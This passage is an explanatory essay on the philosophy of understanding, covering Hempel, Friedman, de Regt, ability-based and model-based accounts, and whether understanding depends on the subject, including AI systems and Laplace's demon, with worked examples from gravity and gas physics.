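# Can an AI System Understand a Phenomenon? How Understanding Depends on Who Understands

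## What does it mean to understand a phenomenon?

To understand a phenomenon is to grasp how it works well enough to explain it, predict it and say what would change under different conditions. A phenomenon can be anything somebody wants to understand, such as the tides, a disease or a pattern in the prime numbers. Philosophers call whoever understands it the epistemic subject. The subject is usually a person but can also be a research community, and whether it can be an AI system is now disputed.

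Plato and Aristotle prized what they called *episteme*. Translators long rendered the word as "knowledge", but several scholars now think "understanding" fits better, because Aristotle held that having *episteme* of a thing requires grasping its cause. Later philosophers focused mostly on knowledge, and in the twentieth century Carl Hempel, a leading theorist of scientific explanation, distrusted talk of understanding as too subjective for science. Philosophers returned to the topic only towards the end of that century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) recounts. They still don't agree on a definition, though they agree fairly well on what not to confuse understanding with.

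### Knowing, feeling and understanding

Höhl (2024), in *Scientific Understanding*, argues that understanding, unlike a piece of knowledge, requires connections. In Höhl's example, a person can know that she has blond hair by looking in a mirror, but to understand why she has it, she must connect it with other things, such as genes, inheritance and her parents' hair.

Knowing the cause of a phenomenon may not be enough to understand it. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei, 2026) repeats a standard case in which an adult tells a child that faulty wiring caused a fire. The child knows the cause but could not explain how faulty wiring starts a fire. Philosophers disagree about how much more the child needs in order to understand it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Grimm objects that understanding would be very rare in daily life if it always required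 knowing the mechanism. In his example, a cook seems to understand that her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions, without knowing any of the chemistry. Others reply that the cook does understand, but only to a small degree.

Understanding often comes with a feeling of "now I see it". Hempel's distrust of understanding began with this feeling, because a bad explanation can produce it and a good one may not. Henk de Regt, a philosopher of science whose account ties understanding to scientists' skills, answered that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding.

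The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the gap between how well people think they understand something and how well they actually do. In their study, as *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes it, people rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, work. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of the items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account, and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, adds that many participants were shocked at their own ignorance, and that the effect was mostly confined to explanations. People judged their knowledge of facts, procedures and stories quite well.

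Experts can go wrong in the same way, even when their answers are right. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil, 2026) gives the example of Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s had to say which of three dice outcomes was the most probable. Newton calculated the correct answer, but his verbal explanation missed the true reason, and anyone who applied it to slight variants of the problem would have got them wrong.

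People also speak of understanding a sentence or a friend. *Some Models of Linguistic Understanding* (Longworth, 2010) examines the conjecture that understanding an utterance is knowing what the speaker said. A listener can know this without understanding the subject. Anyone who speaks English understands the sentence "the Moon's gravity raises the tides", including people who could not explain why most coasts have two high tides a day. Understanding a person may require more. Even if a psychologist plotted exactly how Abraham Lincoln's beliefs, hopes and fears depended on one another, a tradition that runs from Giambattista Vico to R. G. Collingwood holds that the psychologist would still be missing how the world looked to Lincoln. The tides have no point of view, so an oceanographer's understanding of them cannot be incomplete in that way.

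### Grasp and what-if questions

"Grasp" is the usual word for what the child with the faulty wiring lacks. The word is a metaphor, and most attempts to explain it describe a mastery of how things depend on one another. A car mechanic who grasps how engines work can make sense of an engine she has never seen and anticipate how changing one part will affect the rest. Alison Hills, a moral philosopher, calls this mastery cognitive control. Someone may accept on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. A person with cognitive control can draw further conclusions from the connection. Grimm compares what she has to a map with movable values, because she can change one variable in her mind and work out what happens to the others.

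Kareem Khalifa thinks philosophers make too much of grasp. Scientists who test an explanation against its rivals already exercise the abilities that grasp is supposed to involve, so on his view understanding amounts to knowing a correct explanation, and a theory of understanding needs no special notion of grasp. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing a traffic light is red takes an ability, because the knower must be someone who would have noticed if it had been green. These objections are reasons not to treat grasp as a special faculty, but they give much less support to the idea that a person could understand something and be unable to reason with it. Hardly anyone defends that idea, and a student who recites a correct explanation by rote is the standard example of someone who doesn't understand.

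James Woodward, a philosopher of science, gave the idea a testable form. On his account an explanation must answer what-if questions, that is, questions about how the phenomenon would differ if some condition were different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* works through the case of a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the electric field near the wire is

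E = λ / (2πε₀r)

where λ is the charge on each metre of wire, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant of nature. The formula already answers some what-if questions. At twice the distance the field would be half as strong, and with twice the charge it would be twice as strong. Coulomb's law, from which physicists derive the formula, answers more of them, for example what the field would be if someone bent the wire into a loop or flattened it into a plane. The colour of the wire appears nowhere in the derivation, and rightly, because repainting the wire would not change the field.

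What-if questions thus separate relevant information from irrelevant. In Wesley Salmon's example, a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills do not explain this, because he would not have become pregnant without them either. What-if questions are also hard to answer from memory, because a questioner can always choose a case that nobody has listed. Slight variants of the dice problem, for example, expose the flaw in Newton's explanation. The number of such questions an explanation can be used to answer is a rough measure of its depth. Under Hooke's law, a spring pulls back in proportion to how far it is stretched, but this holds only until the stretch is too great. Newton's law of gravitation holds over a far wider range of masses and distances, so it can be used to answer many more questions.

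Woodward's account is about causes and is not meant to cover mathematics, where nobody can intervene on a number. The nearest mathematical equivalent is asking what would happen to a theorem if we dropped or weakened an assumption.

Understanding comes in degrees, since a person may be able to answer few such questions or many. People may also understand different aspects of the same thing. In Ylikoski's example of a personal computer, one owner understands a piece of software, another understands the hardware, and most people can only use the machine, so there is little point in asking who understands the computer without specifying which aspect. Depth of understanding can also be measured in several ways. One person may be able to repair more faults than another, predict the computer's behaviour in a wider range of circumstances, or answer more kinds of question about it. A person can have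 one of these abilities without the others. For example, a gifted repairer may be unable to state the principles, which science requires someone to state.

The standard for understanding also varies with the setting. A child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round gets credit, in Wei's example, for understanding the Earth's orbit. The same answer would not pass in an undergraduate seminar, and the undergraduate's answer would not satisfy a panel of astrophysicists. Kelp, in *Understanding Phenomena*, defines maximal understanding as fully comprehensive and maximally well-connected knowledge of the phenomenon, and treats lesser degrees as approximations to it. *Explicating objectual understanding* grades a subject on three separate scales: how well she can use a theory, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. A yes or no answer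 to "does she understand it?" depends on a standard that somebody has set, and the same holds when the question is about a machine.

### Ability-based and model-based accounts

Philosophers agree more about these signs of understanding than about what understanding is. On an ability-based account, it is the ability to do certain things, such as explain the phenomenon and answer what-if questions about it. On a model-based account, it is having the right internal representation of the phenomenon. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) sorts the options for AI into these two families and notes that some people would add to either a requirement about causal history or conscious experience.

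Ylikoski argues that understanding is an ability. A teacher judges whether a pupil understands by what the pupil can do, not by guessing at representations in the pupil's head. Even to check whether the pupil's inner model was correct, the teacher would have to rely on the pupil's performance. Ylikoski allows that an inner model may be among the causes of understanding. But different arrangements could support the same performance, and scientists do much of their thinking with diagrams, equations and instruments outside their heads.

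In *Beyond Explanation*, Dellsén proposes a model-based account, on which a person understands a phenomenon when she grasps a sufficiently accurate and comprehensive model of the network of dependence relations it belongs to. The more accurate and comprehensive the model, the better she understands. A critic may suspect that "grasps" makes an ability part of the account, but an example from Chen and colleagues gives a reason to include one. They imagine a person whose brain demonstrably encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. Most people would hesitate to say that she understands the law, so encoding it seems not to be enough.

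On ability-based accounts, understanding is hard to establish by testing, because a test covers a finite number of cases and an ability extends beyond them. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, describe a doctor who has consulted an AI model about a puzzling patient. The model may have scored 95% on a diagnostic benchmark, a standard set of test cases, by relying heavily on shortcuts. The doctor also cannot judge the model by its record with similar patients, because which patients count as similar depends on the disease she is trying to identify.

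### A look-up table and a formula

Chen and colleagues compare the two families using a pair of simple programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a list of observed distances and returns the one that matches the time. EQUATION computes d = ½gt², where d is the distance, t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared on Earth. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76%. EQUATION gets some answers wrong because it leaves out air resistance, which affected the falls that LOOK-UP records.

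A numerical example shows what the scores leave out. A heavy steel ball falls through air with a terminal speed of 100 metres per second and air resistance proportional to the square of its speed. LOOK-UP lists how far the ball has fallen after one, two and three seconds.

| Time | Actual fall | LOOK-UP | EQUATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 4.9 m | 4.9 m | 4.9 m |
| 2 s | 19.5 m | 19.5 m | 19.6 m |
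| 2.5 s | 30.3 m | no entry | 30.6 m |
| 3 s | 43.5 m | 43.5 m | 44.1 m |
| 4 s | 76.5 m | no entry | 78.4 m |

If answers must be correct to the nearest tenth of a metre and most questions use the listed times, LOOK-UP will win. But it has no answer for two and a half seconds, which isn't on its list. A programmer could make it take the midpoint between the neighbouring entries, but that gives 31.5 metres, which is less accurate than the formula's answer. A midpoint rule is also a simple theory of how distance depends on time, so a program that uses one is no longer just a list. On the Moon, where g is about 1.6, EQUATION gives 3.2 metres for a two-second fall once someone changes that one number, while LOOK-UP still returns 19.5.

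The comparison is useful even to readers who doubt that a one-line program can understand gravity. A model-based account favours EQUATION because it explicitly represents how distance depends on time, while LOOK-UP contains at most the data from which a person might work that out. An ability-based account favours neither program until someone specifies which abilities count. A scientist who equates understanding with the test score must favour LOOK-UP, which scored 83 to EQUATION's 76. Most researchers who test AI systems care about generalization, meaning performance on cases beyond those a system has stored or trained on, and EQUATION does better on that measure.

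Ability-based and model-based accounts treat a bigger table differently. Suppose someone extended LOOK-UP to every thousandth of a second, for every kind of ball and every planet. No practical test of distances would expose a weakness in it, and it would be more accurate than the formula wherever there was air. Defenders of an ability-based account must then either credit the table with understanding or name something else it cannot do, such as explain why doubling the time roughly quadruples the distance. Defenders of a model-based account can still deny that the table understands, but they have to say which internal structures count and then find them, which is easy in a one-line program and hard in a large neural network.

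EQUATION is also strictly false, because it describes a fall without air. Scientists call such deliberate falsehoods idealizations; the textbook example is the frictionless plane. Catherine Elgin and Angela Potochnik conclude that understanding does not require true representations. Elgin compares an idealization to a paint sample that differs slightly from the real shade but still gives access to the colour. Potochnik argues that scientists get right the causal patterns that interest them and misrepresent the rest. Michael Strevens replies that the falsehoods are harmless because they concern only factors that make no difference to what the scientist wants to explain. On his view, setting the long-range forces between molecules to zero in the ideal gas law is a way of indicating that those forces do not matter to the behaviour in question. His account fits the steel ball, at least for the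 first second or two, but air makes most of the difference to how a feather falls, so someone who applied the same formula to a feather would misunderstand its fall. Even if understanding is compatible with some falsehoods, then, it is not compatible with all of them, and both sides have to explain which ones are acceptable.

### The phenomenon and the model that represents it

Discussions of understanding and AI often shift between understanding a phenomenon and understanding the AI model that represents it. The philosopher John Greco distinguishes the object of understanding from its vehicle. A good map of Midtown Manhattan is a vehicle that helps a visitor understand how the streets are laid out. The map becomes the object only for someone who studies its colours and fonts. Similarly, a doctor who asks why a patient's kidneys are failing wants to understand a disease, but if she asks why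 the AI model produced that diagnosis, she wants to understand the model. Neural networks are opaque even to the people who build them, which engineers call the black box problem. This problem concerns the model, so Chen and colleagues treat it as a question about human understanding, with a person as the subject and the machine as the object.

Understanding one target does not guarantee understanding the other. LOOK-UP is about as transparent as a program can be, because it finds a row and returns the number beside it. A person can understand this program completely without knowing why the ball falls.

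## Why does understanding depend on who understands?

A physicist who knows the formula d = ½gt² can use it to explain why a stone dropped from four times the height takes only twice as long to land, and to say how much longer it would take on the Moon. A six-year-old can copy out the same formula without a mistake and be none the wiser about falling. Since both have the same formula, the difference must lie in what each of them can do with it. The argument that understanding depends on who understands generalizes from cases like this one:

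1. A subject understands a phenomenon by means of a representation only if it can use the representation to explain the phenomenon and to answer what-if questions about it correctly.
2. Whether a subject can do this depends on its epistemic capacities, meaning what it can do with information. They include its memory, speed, concepts, senses and trained skills.
3. Subjects differ in these capacities, and some of the differences are large enough to decide whether a subject can use a given representation.
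4. The same representation can therefore give understanding to one subject and none to another.

A representation here may be an equation, a diagram, a written theory or a computer model. The conclusion is the thesis of subject-relativity.

The argument depends mainly on the claim that understanding requires being able to use a representation. Ylikoski directly supports this claim in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding*, where he argues for treating understanding as an ability. Defenders of model-based accounts can accept it too, provided they require a subject to grasp its inner model and not merely have one. Only philosophers who think a correct representation is enough for understanding would have to reject it.

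Trained skill is the most familiar of the capacities. An electronics engineer who looks at the circuit diagram of an amplifier can see why the sound distorts at high volume and how a larger resistor would change that, while most people see only lines and symbols. Understanding also depends on the senses. A spectrogram, which plots the frequencies in a sound against time, contains nearly everything needed to identify a spoken word. Most people can't read one, but they would recognize the word at once if they heard the recording. Memory also limits what someone can understand, and training can increase it only so far. An engineer who takes in a diagram of twenty components at a glance could not hold twenty million in mind, even if the diagram were just as clear.

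Engineers rarely work from memory, and their software can handle very large circuits. In *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024) argue that understanding very often depends on an aid. In one of their examples, Bob is bad at explaining or recognizing safe driving, but he has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him. It is odd to say that Bob understands safe driving, but less odd to say that Bob and the car together understand it. Any claim about what a subject can understand therefore has to specify which equipment counts as part of the subject.

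### Two corollaries

Suppose an AI system produces a model of a disease that no doctor can make sense of. If subject-relativity is true, the system may still understand the disease, because a subject with a larger memory or different concepts might be able to use the model well. But it may also not understand the disease, because the model could be as meaningless to everyone as a page of random numbers. Deciding between these possibilities requires other evidence, such as the system's answers to new what-if questions.

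It also follows that the doctors do not come to understand the disease by owning the system or reading its output, even if the system understands it. They are like someone who has inherited a library in a language she cannot read. The books may contain the answer to her question, but she knows no more than before until she learns the language or finds a translator.

In this argument, the ability to use a representation is necessary for understanding but may not be sufficient, so neither corollary shows that any AI system understands anything. Someone who thinks understanding also requires conscious experience can accept every step and still deny that any machine understands.

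People who judge whether a system understands have limited capacities too. Zhang and colleagues call the judge a verifier and give the example of a person who cannot tell English from French. After watching the language model Claude respond to French, this person may conclude that it understands English. The same weakness could also lead a judge to miss real understanding. For example, an examiner who can't follow a correct but unfamiliar answer may mark it wrong, as sometimes happens to students who use unusual methods.

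### Hempel, Friedman and the word "pragmatic"

The idea that understanding depends on who understands served as a reason for keeping understanding out of the philosophy of science long before anyone applied the idea to machines. Hempel observed in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation and Other Essays in the Philosophy of Science* (1965) that to explain something to a person is to make him understand it, and that an account may do this for one person but not for another. The other person may find the account unintelligible or irrelevant to what puzzles him, or may not think the matter needs explaining.

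Hempel took an example from a newspaper story about a man whose house got cold whenever he watched television in winter. To understand why, the man only had to learn that the television stood directly under the thermostat, so it warmed the thermostat and shut off the heating. A listener who knows how thermostats work can fill in the rest of this explanation, but one who doesn't may still be satisfied. An explanation can therefore satisfy somebody without being logically complete. Hempel thought that philosophers of science should study logical completeness rather than whether an explanation satisfies somebody.

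Hempel modeled his concept of explanation on mathematical proof. A beginner may be convinced by an argument that a mathematician would not count as a proof, and may find a proof that illuminates the mathematician unintelligible. The psychologist Jean Piaget studied how standards of proof vary among children of different ages, but mathematicians judge whether a proof is valid by checking that the conclusion follows from the axioms, not by consulting such studies. Hempel wanted a concept of explanation that likewise made no reference to persons. On his deductive-nomological model, an explanation is a valid argument that derives the phenomenon from at least one general law and the particular circumstances. He accepted that understanding varies from person to person, and concluded that a theory of explanation should abstract from that variation.

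Friedman (1974), in *Explanation and Scientific Understanding*, found that this reasoning equivocates on the word "pragmatic", which Hempel had applied to understanding. The word can mean either that a notion concerns people's thoughts and beliefs or that it varies from one individual to the next. Understanding obviously concerns people's thoughts, but it doesn't follow that it varies with the individual. Friedman compared it with rational belief. Beliefs are states of people, but if certain evidence makes a belief rational for one person, it presumably does so for anyone who has that evidence.

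Friedman wanted a notion of understanding by which the theories of Newton, Maxwell, Einstein and Bohr all provide it, regardless of what people in each period found natural. He proposed that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena that people have to accept as basic. For example, the motion of molecules explains both why water boils and why gases exert pressure, so a person who accepts the one fact about molecules doesn't have to accept the other two separately. Understanding couldn't be defined as familiarity, because people are familiar with refrigerators but mostly don't understand them.

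Friedman's distinction is sound, but it allows more subject-relativity than he may have intended. He asked for a sense of understanding that is constant "for a relatively large class of people". People in such a class presumably share enough intelligence and training to follow the same explanations. His argument doesn't imply that a subject outside the class could understand what they understand, or that they could understand what that subject does. His comparison with rational belief also leaves out differences in ability, since two people may have the same evidence and only one of them may be able to see what it supports.

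### De Regt's two criteria

Unlike Hempel, De Regt made the subject who understands part of his account. *Focusing on Scientific Understanding* (De Regt, Leonelli and Eigner, 2009) distinguishes explanation from understanding by what each relates. Explanation can relate just a theory and a phenomenon, so a philosopher can say that the theory explains the phenomenon without mentioning anybody. Understanding always relates a theory, a phenomenon and somebody who uses the theory to understand the phenomenon.

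De Regt's account of understanding centers on intelligibility. *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding* (de Regt and Dieks, 2003) calls its criterion for intelligibility "essentially contextual", because which theories meet it depends on the circumstances and can change over time. De Regt's book *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) defines intelligibility as the value that scientists attach to whichever qualities of a theory make it easier for them to use. Using a theory here means exercising the skill and judgment needed to build explanations with it. Simplicity, familiar causes, a wide scope or the possibility of drawing a picture may help, but different scientists get help from different qualities. *Technological Understanding* (De Jong and De Haro, 2025), which extends the account to devices such as MRI scanners, describes intelligibility as a match between a theory's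 virtues and the skills, background knowledge and aims of the community that uses it. A theory's intelligibility can therefore change when its users change, even if the theory stays the same.

De Regt states two criteria:

- **Criterion for Understanding Phenomena.** Scientists understand a phenomenon if and only if there is an explanation of it that rests on an intelligible theory and that satisfies two basic values. These are empirical adequacy, which means agreement with the observations, and internal consistency.
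- **Criterion for Intelligible Theories.** A theory, in at least one of its representations, is intelligible for scientists in a given context if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences without doing exact calculations.

The criterion for phenomena is necessary and sufficient, but the criterion for theories is only sufficient, as *Towards a Benchmark for Scientific Understanding in Humans and Machines* (Barman, Caron and colleagues, 2024) points out before adapting both to AI systems. A theory that fails the test may be intelligible in some other way, and the test suits mathematical theories, like those of physics, better than theories in, say, psychology. Mieke Boon, a philosopher of the engineering sciences, still thinks the criterion for theories is too narrow. De Jong and De Haro report her view that a theory is intelligible to people who can reason with it to solve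 relevant problems, even if they can't foresee its consequences qualitatively.

Boon's version is also easier to apply to subjects unlike us. People value qualitative insight partly because exact calculation is slow and tiring, and a scientist who can guess the general form of an answer avoids much useless work. A subject that could calculate exactly and instantly would have much less need to guess. Failing de Regt's test would show only that it uses theories differently from physicists.

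### How a gas behaves, without calculation

The kinetic theory of gases shows how the test for intelligible theories works in practice. According to the theory, a gas consists of a huge number of molecules that fly about and bounce off the walls of their container. The pressure of the gas is the combined effect of these collisions, and its temperature depends on how energetically the molecules move.

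Suppose somebody heats a gas in a sealed steel bottle, so that its volume cannot change. Heating makes the molecules move faster, so they hit the walls harder. They also hit the walls more often, because they cross the bottle in less time. The pressure must therefore rise. The University of Calgary's *Pressure and Temperature*, part of a chemistry textbook, gives essentially this account, and a reader can follow it without writing any equations.

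We can use the same picture to answer other what-if questions. If we squeeze the gas into half the space at the same temperature, the molecules hit the walls more often, though no harder, so the pressure rises again. If one wall can slide, heating the gas will push that wall outwards. James Clerk Maxwell, one of the founders of the theory, valued this kind of reasoning. He welcomed a new idea from the physicist Rudolf Clausius because he hoped to reach important conclusions about gases "without much symbolical calculation".

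Calculation adds the amounts. A molecule of mass m that bounces straight back and forth at speed v between walls a distance L apart hits a given wall once every 2L/v seconds. Each hit reverses its motion and so delivers a momentum of 2mv. The average force on the wall is the momentum per hit divided by the time between hits:

F = 2mv ÷ (2L/v) = mv²/L

Speed counts twice in this formula because faster molecules hit the walls both harder and more often. If the gas warms from 300 to 330 kelvin (about 27 to 57 degrees Celsius), typical molecular speeds rise by about 4.9 per cent. The molecules then hit the walls 4.9 per cent harder and 4.9 per cent more often, so the pressure rises by 10 per cent.

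A student who has memorized the gas law, pV = nRT, will get the same 10 per cent. Here p is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant, so if V and n stay fixed, p must rise in proportion to T. The student may have no idea why. She can work out what happens when these quantities change, but not what would happen if the molecules stuck to the walls instead of bouncing off. Someone with the kinetic picture can work out that a molecule that sticks delivers only half the momentum of one that bounces straight back, and that the pressure will soon fall as the gas runs out of free molecules.

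The picture alone leaves some questions open. Suppose someone replaces the gas with the same number of heavier molecules at the same temperature. Heavier molecules move more slowly, so they hit the walls less often, but each one has more mass. The picture gives one reason to expect a lower pressure and another to expect a higher one, and only calculation shows that the two effects cancel exactly for an ideal gas. Qualitative insight and calculation therefore support each other, and a person with only the picture would understand less than a person with both.

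The picture suits people because they have thrown balls and expect a faster ball to hit harder. A subject that had never dealt with moving bodies might get nothing from a description of tiny balls but do well with the equations.

Not everything that people can use in this way gives them understanding. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, a generally admiring review of de Regt's book, objects that a just-so story, an explanation invented to fit facts already known, could be intelligible, consistent and compatible with the observations. The review also reports that de Regt accepts that in some contexts the length of a shadow explains the height of the flagpole that casts it, which most philosophers think gets the explanation backwards. These objections count against his claim that intelligibility, empirical adequacy and consistency are together sufficient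 for understanding. They don't affect the four-step argument, which makes usability only a necessary condition and also requires correct answers to what-if questions. A just-so story will usually fail to meet that second requirement when somebody asks about a case its author didn't have in mind.

### Schrödinger, Heisenberg and limited minds

Physicists have often disagreed about which theories they could understand. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin said that the test of understanding a subject in physics is whether we can make a mechanical model of it. Quantum theory did not meet that test. In 1925 and 1926 Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues developed matrix mechanics, in which physicists use arrays of numbers to calculate what experimenters will observe, without any picture of what an electron is doing inside the atom. Erwin Schrödinger complained that the theory lacked *Anschaulichkeit*,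 a German word that covers both being intelligible and being possible to picture. In 1928 he wrote that people cannot change their habit of thinking in space and time, and "what we cannot comprehend within it we cannot understand at all". Heisenberg thought that a theory nobody can visualize may still provide understanding. In a 1927 paper he proposed that physicists intuitively grasp a theory when they can see its qualitative consequences in all simple cases, which is close to the test de Regt later adopted.

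The dispute partly supports subject-relativity. Schrödinger's theory, wave mechanics, described the atom with a wave equation of a type most physicists already knew how to handle, and many were relieved to adopt it. In 1926 Schrödinger argued that the two theories were mathematically equivalent. If so, physicists had two representations with the same consequences, and which one a physicist found intelligible depended largely on training. Schrödinger's remark that "we" cannot understand what we cannot picture was a claim about human capacities in general. It now looks doubtful, because later generations learned quantum theory as students and reason with it fluently.

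But Schrödinger must have been able to use matrix mechanics, since he compared it with his own theory in detail. Part of his complaint must have been that he would not accept such a theory as an account of what atoms are like. Christiaan Huygens had earlier reacted in a similar way to Newton's theory of gravitation. He followed the mathematics but still thought it absurd that one body should attract another across empty space. Scientists who call a theory unintelligible sometimes mean that they can't work with it and sometimes that they can't believe it. Only the first meaning bears on whether understanding depends on capacities, so physicists' complaints are weaker evidence than they may seem.

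Potochnik argues more broadly in *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) that the world's causes are too tangled for people to follow in full, so scientists look for causal patterns that are simple enough for human minds and relevant to human concerns. In the kinetic theory of gases, for example, physicists work with averages and pretend that molecules are tiny balls, because a litre of air contains about 2.5 × 10²² molecules and nobody could follow them one by one. Laplace's demon, an imaginary intellect that can track every particle, could predict the pressure without doing either. If Potochnik is right, textbook explanations reflect human limits as well as what the world is like. It is hard to tell how much each contributes, because until very recently only people did science and there was nothing to compare their explanations with.

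### Relative to capacities, or a matter of opinion?

Understanding can be relative to who understands without being a matter of opinion. Grass is food for a cow, whose gut microbes can break down cellulose, but a person who tried to live on it would starve, even if she believed it was food. A smooth vertical wall is climbable for a gecko but not for a dog. In each case the answer depends on who is eating or climbing, not on what anyone thinks.

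Understanding is similar in this respect. The people in Rozenblit and Keil's study thought they understood zips, but found they were wrong when they had to explain one. De Regt and colleagues relate that Michael Scriven, an early critic of Hempel, argued in 1962 that understanding is no more a matter of subjective appraisal than knowledge is, since both are "tested in examinations". De Jong and De Haro see a recent consensus that a notion can be pragmatic, meaning that it concerns what people can use for their purposes, and still be objective. Communities may differ in what they find intelligible, but an outsider can check whether each community's members can foresee the consequences of their theories.

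The comparison with food has limits. A person cannot learn to digest grass, but she can learn to read a circuit diagram, so someone who cannot understand something today might understand it after training. Understanding also depends on a standard that somebody has set, while digestion mostly does not. Whether a given subject meets that standard is still a question of fact.

Understanding also depends on the subject's interests. Bas van Fraassen treats explanations as answers to why-questions and holds that what counts as an answer depends on the context. After a road accident, a highway engineer and a doctor with the same general intelligence and education will want different explanations, one about the camber of the bend and one about the driver's blood sugar. The four-step argument applies even to subjects who ask the same question and have the same answer in front of them, so it doesn't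 rely on differences in interests.

### Is only the communication relative?

Some philosophers object that an explanation itself does not depend on its audience. If a power cut stopped a clock, the power cut explains why the clock stopped, whether or not anybody knows what electricity is. A teacher may have to put this differently to a child and to an engineer, but on this objectivist view she is changing only how she communicates the same explanation.

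*Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* (Lloyd and Anderson, 1993) describes Wesley Salmon's argument that a purely pragmatic account of explanation cannot capture which facts are objectively relevant. Salmon suggested drawing on Peter Railton's idea of an ideal explanatory text, which would set out everything relevant to why an event happened. Any explanation someone actually gives conveys part of this text. The audience's interests and abilities may affect which part is worth conveying, but not what belongs in the text.

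J. D. Trout reached a similar position from psychology. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout (2002) noted that scientists and laypeople alike treat the sense of understanding as a cue that an explanation is correct. *Understanding Physics* (2021) summarizes him as arguing that this feeling has deceived scientists throughout history, and that genuine understanding depends on explanations that are at least approximately correct. In *Discussion note*, De Regt (2004) accused Trout of denouncing understanding as irrelevant or even dangerous, and Trout replied that he had distinguished genuine understanding from the counterfeit kind. *An Inferential Model of Scientific Understanding* places the two at opposite ends of a spectrum, but they agree that the feeling doesn't prove an explanation correct. They disagree about the role of scientists' skills. De Regt maintains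 in *The epistemic value of understanding* (2009) that pragmatic aspects of explanation are crucial to the aims of science, whereas Trout emphasizes the explanation's accuracy.

The best reply to the objectivists is to grant that explanations are objective and claim only that understanding depends on the subject. Objectivist definitions of understanding involve a subject too. For Strevens, to understand why something happens is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and for Khalifa it is, roughly, to know one. Whether someone grasps or knows an explanation depends partly on their abilities. Both philosophers can therefore hold that the correct explanation is the same for everyone but that only some subjects can use it to understand.

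Understanding depends on who understands even when no communication is involved. A physicist may derive a correct equation on her own and be unable for months to tell what it implies. She has the right representation but cannot yet use it, while a colleague with a better feel for that kind of mathematics might see the consequences in an afternoon.

Hu (2021), in *Hempel on scientific understanding*, offers a more sophisticated objectivism. Hempel appears to have held three claims that seem inconsistent: understanding depends on a person's beliefs and cognitive abilities, the quality of an explanation does not, and a good explanation is one that provides understanding. Hu reconciles them by introducing ideal scientists, who start out puzzled by the phenomenon but can tell whether each statement in an explanation is true, see whether the conclusion follows, and apply the theory to a variety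 of cases. An explanation is objectively good if it would enable ideal scientists to understand the phenomenon, and since they all have the required abilities, an explanation that enlightens one of them will enlighten the rest. Explanations also have the practical goal of helping real people understand, which an objectively good explanation may fail to do. Hu claims only that this argument would have made Hempel's position consistent, not that Hempel ever stated it.

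Anyone who adopts this solution has to say how able the ideal scientists are. If their abilities are those of a well-trained human, then whether an explanation is good still depends on human abilities. If they can follow an argument of any length, then a derivation with a trillion steps may be an excellent explanation even though no human will ever understand anything from it. An objectivist can accept this and keep the standard Hempel wanted, which does not change with the audience. But an ideal scientist would then gain understanding from the derivation and a human reader would not, which is the thesis of subject-relativity.

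## Would a complete description be enough for understanding?

In 1814 the French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined a reader far more capable than any ideal scientist. *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* describes an intelligence that knows every force in nature and the position of every body at one instant, and is "sufficiently vast to submit these data to analysis". It could describe the motions of the largest bodies and the lightest atom with one formula, and so work out the whole past and future. Later writers called it Laplace's demon.

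Laplace thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from such an intelligence, and that astronomy gave only a feeble idea of it. Even predicting the return of one comet took Alexis Clairaut what Laplace called immense calculations. Clairaut expected Halley's comet to pass closest to the Sun around the beginning of April 1759, and it did so in the middle of March. Laplace held that a molecule of air follows its path just as surely as a planet does, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different.

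*Laplace's Gremlin and Irreducibility* (2026), a blog post, argues that Laplace's real point was that people need probability because of their ignorance. The post divides the power of Laplace's demon into laws, data and computation. A complete description can contain the laws and the data, but the reader has to supply the computation.

Quantum physics suggests that some events happen by chance, in which case not even the demon could predict everything. But we could ask the same questions about a demon that knew the exact probability of every event.

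### A mole of gas, atom by atom

A mole of helium contains about 6.02 × 10²³ atoms. It weighs four grams and fills about 24 litres at room temperature and ordinary pressure. In classical physics, describing one atom takes three numbers for its position and three for its velocity, so describing the whole gas at one instant takes

6 × 6.02 × 10²³ ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁴ numbers.

Someone who read one number a second, day and night, would need about 1.1 × 10¹⁷ years to finish the list, roughly eight million times the age of the universe. Each atom also collides with others billions of times a second, so the list would be out of date before the reader finished the first line. The pressure, volume and temperature would take three seconds to read. For a known amount of gas, two of them are enough, because the third can be calculated from the gas law.

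Computers are closer to the demon than people are, but still far from it. A machine that read a quintillion (10¹⁸) numbers a second would finish the list in six weeks. Storing the list at eight bytes a number would take about 3 × 10²⁵ bytes, far more than all the world's data centres can hold.

The long description contains everything in the short one, since anyone who could process the list could calculate the pressure from it. The reverse isn't true, because an enormous number of arrangements of atoms have the same pressure, volume and temperature. Yet people understand gases using the short description and a rough picture of flying molecules. A complete description is therefore not enough for a human. It is less clear whether it would be enough for the demon, which could read and use all of it.

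### Could the demon answer every what-if question?

The simplest argument that the demon understands is that it could answer any what-if question. If asked what would have happened had Halley's comet passed closer to Jupiter, it would change the comet's position and recalculate.

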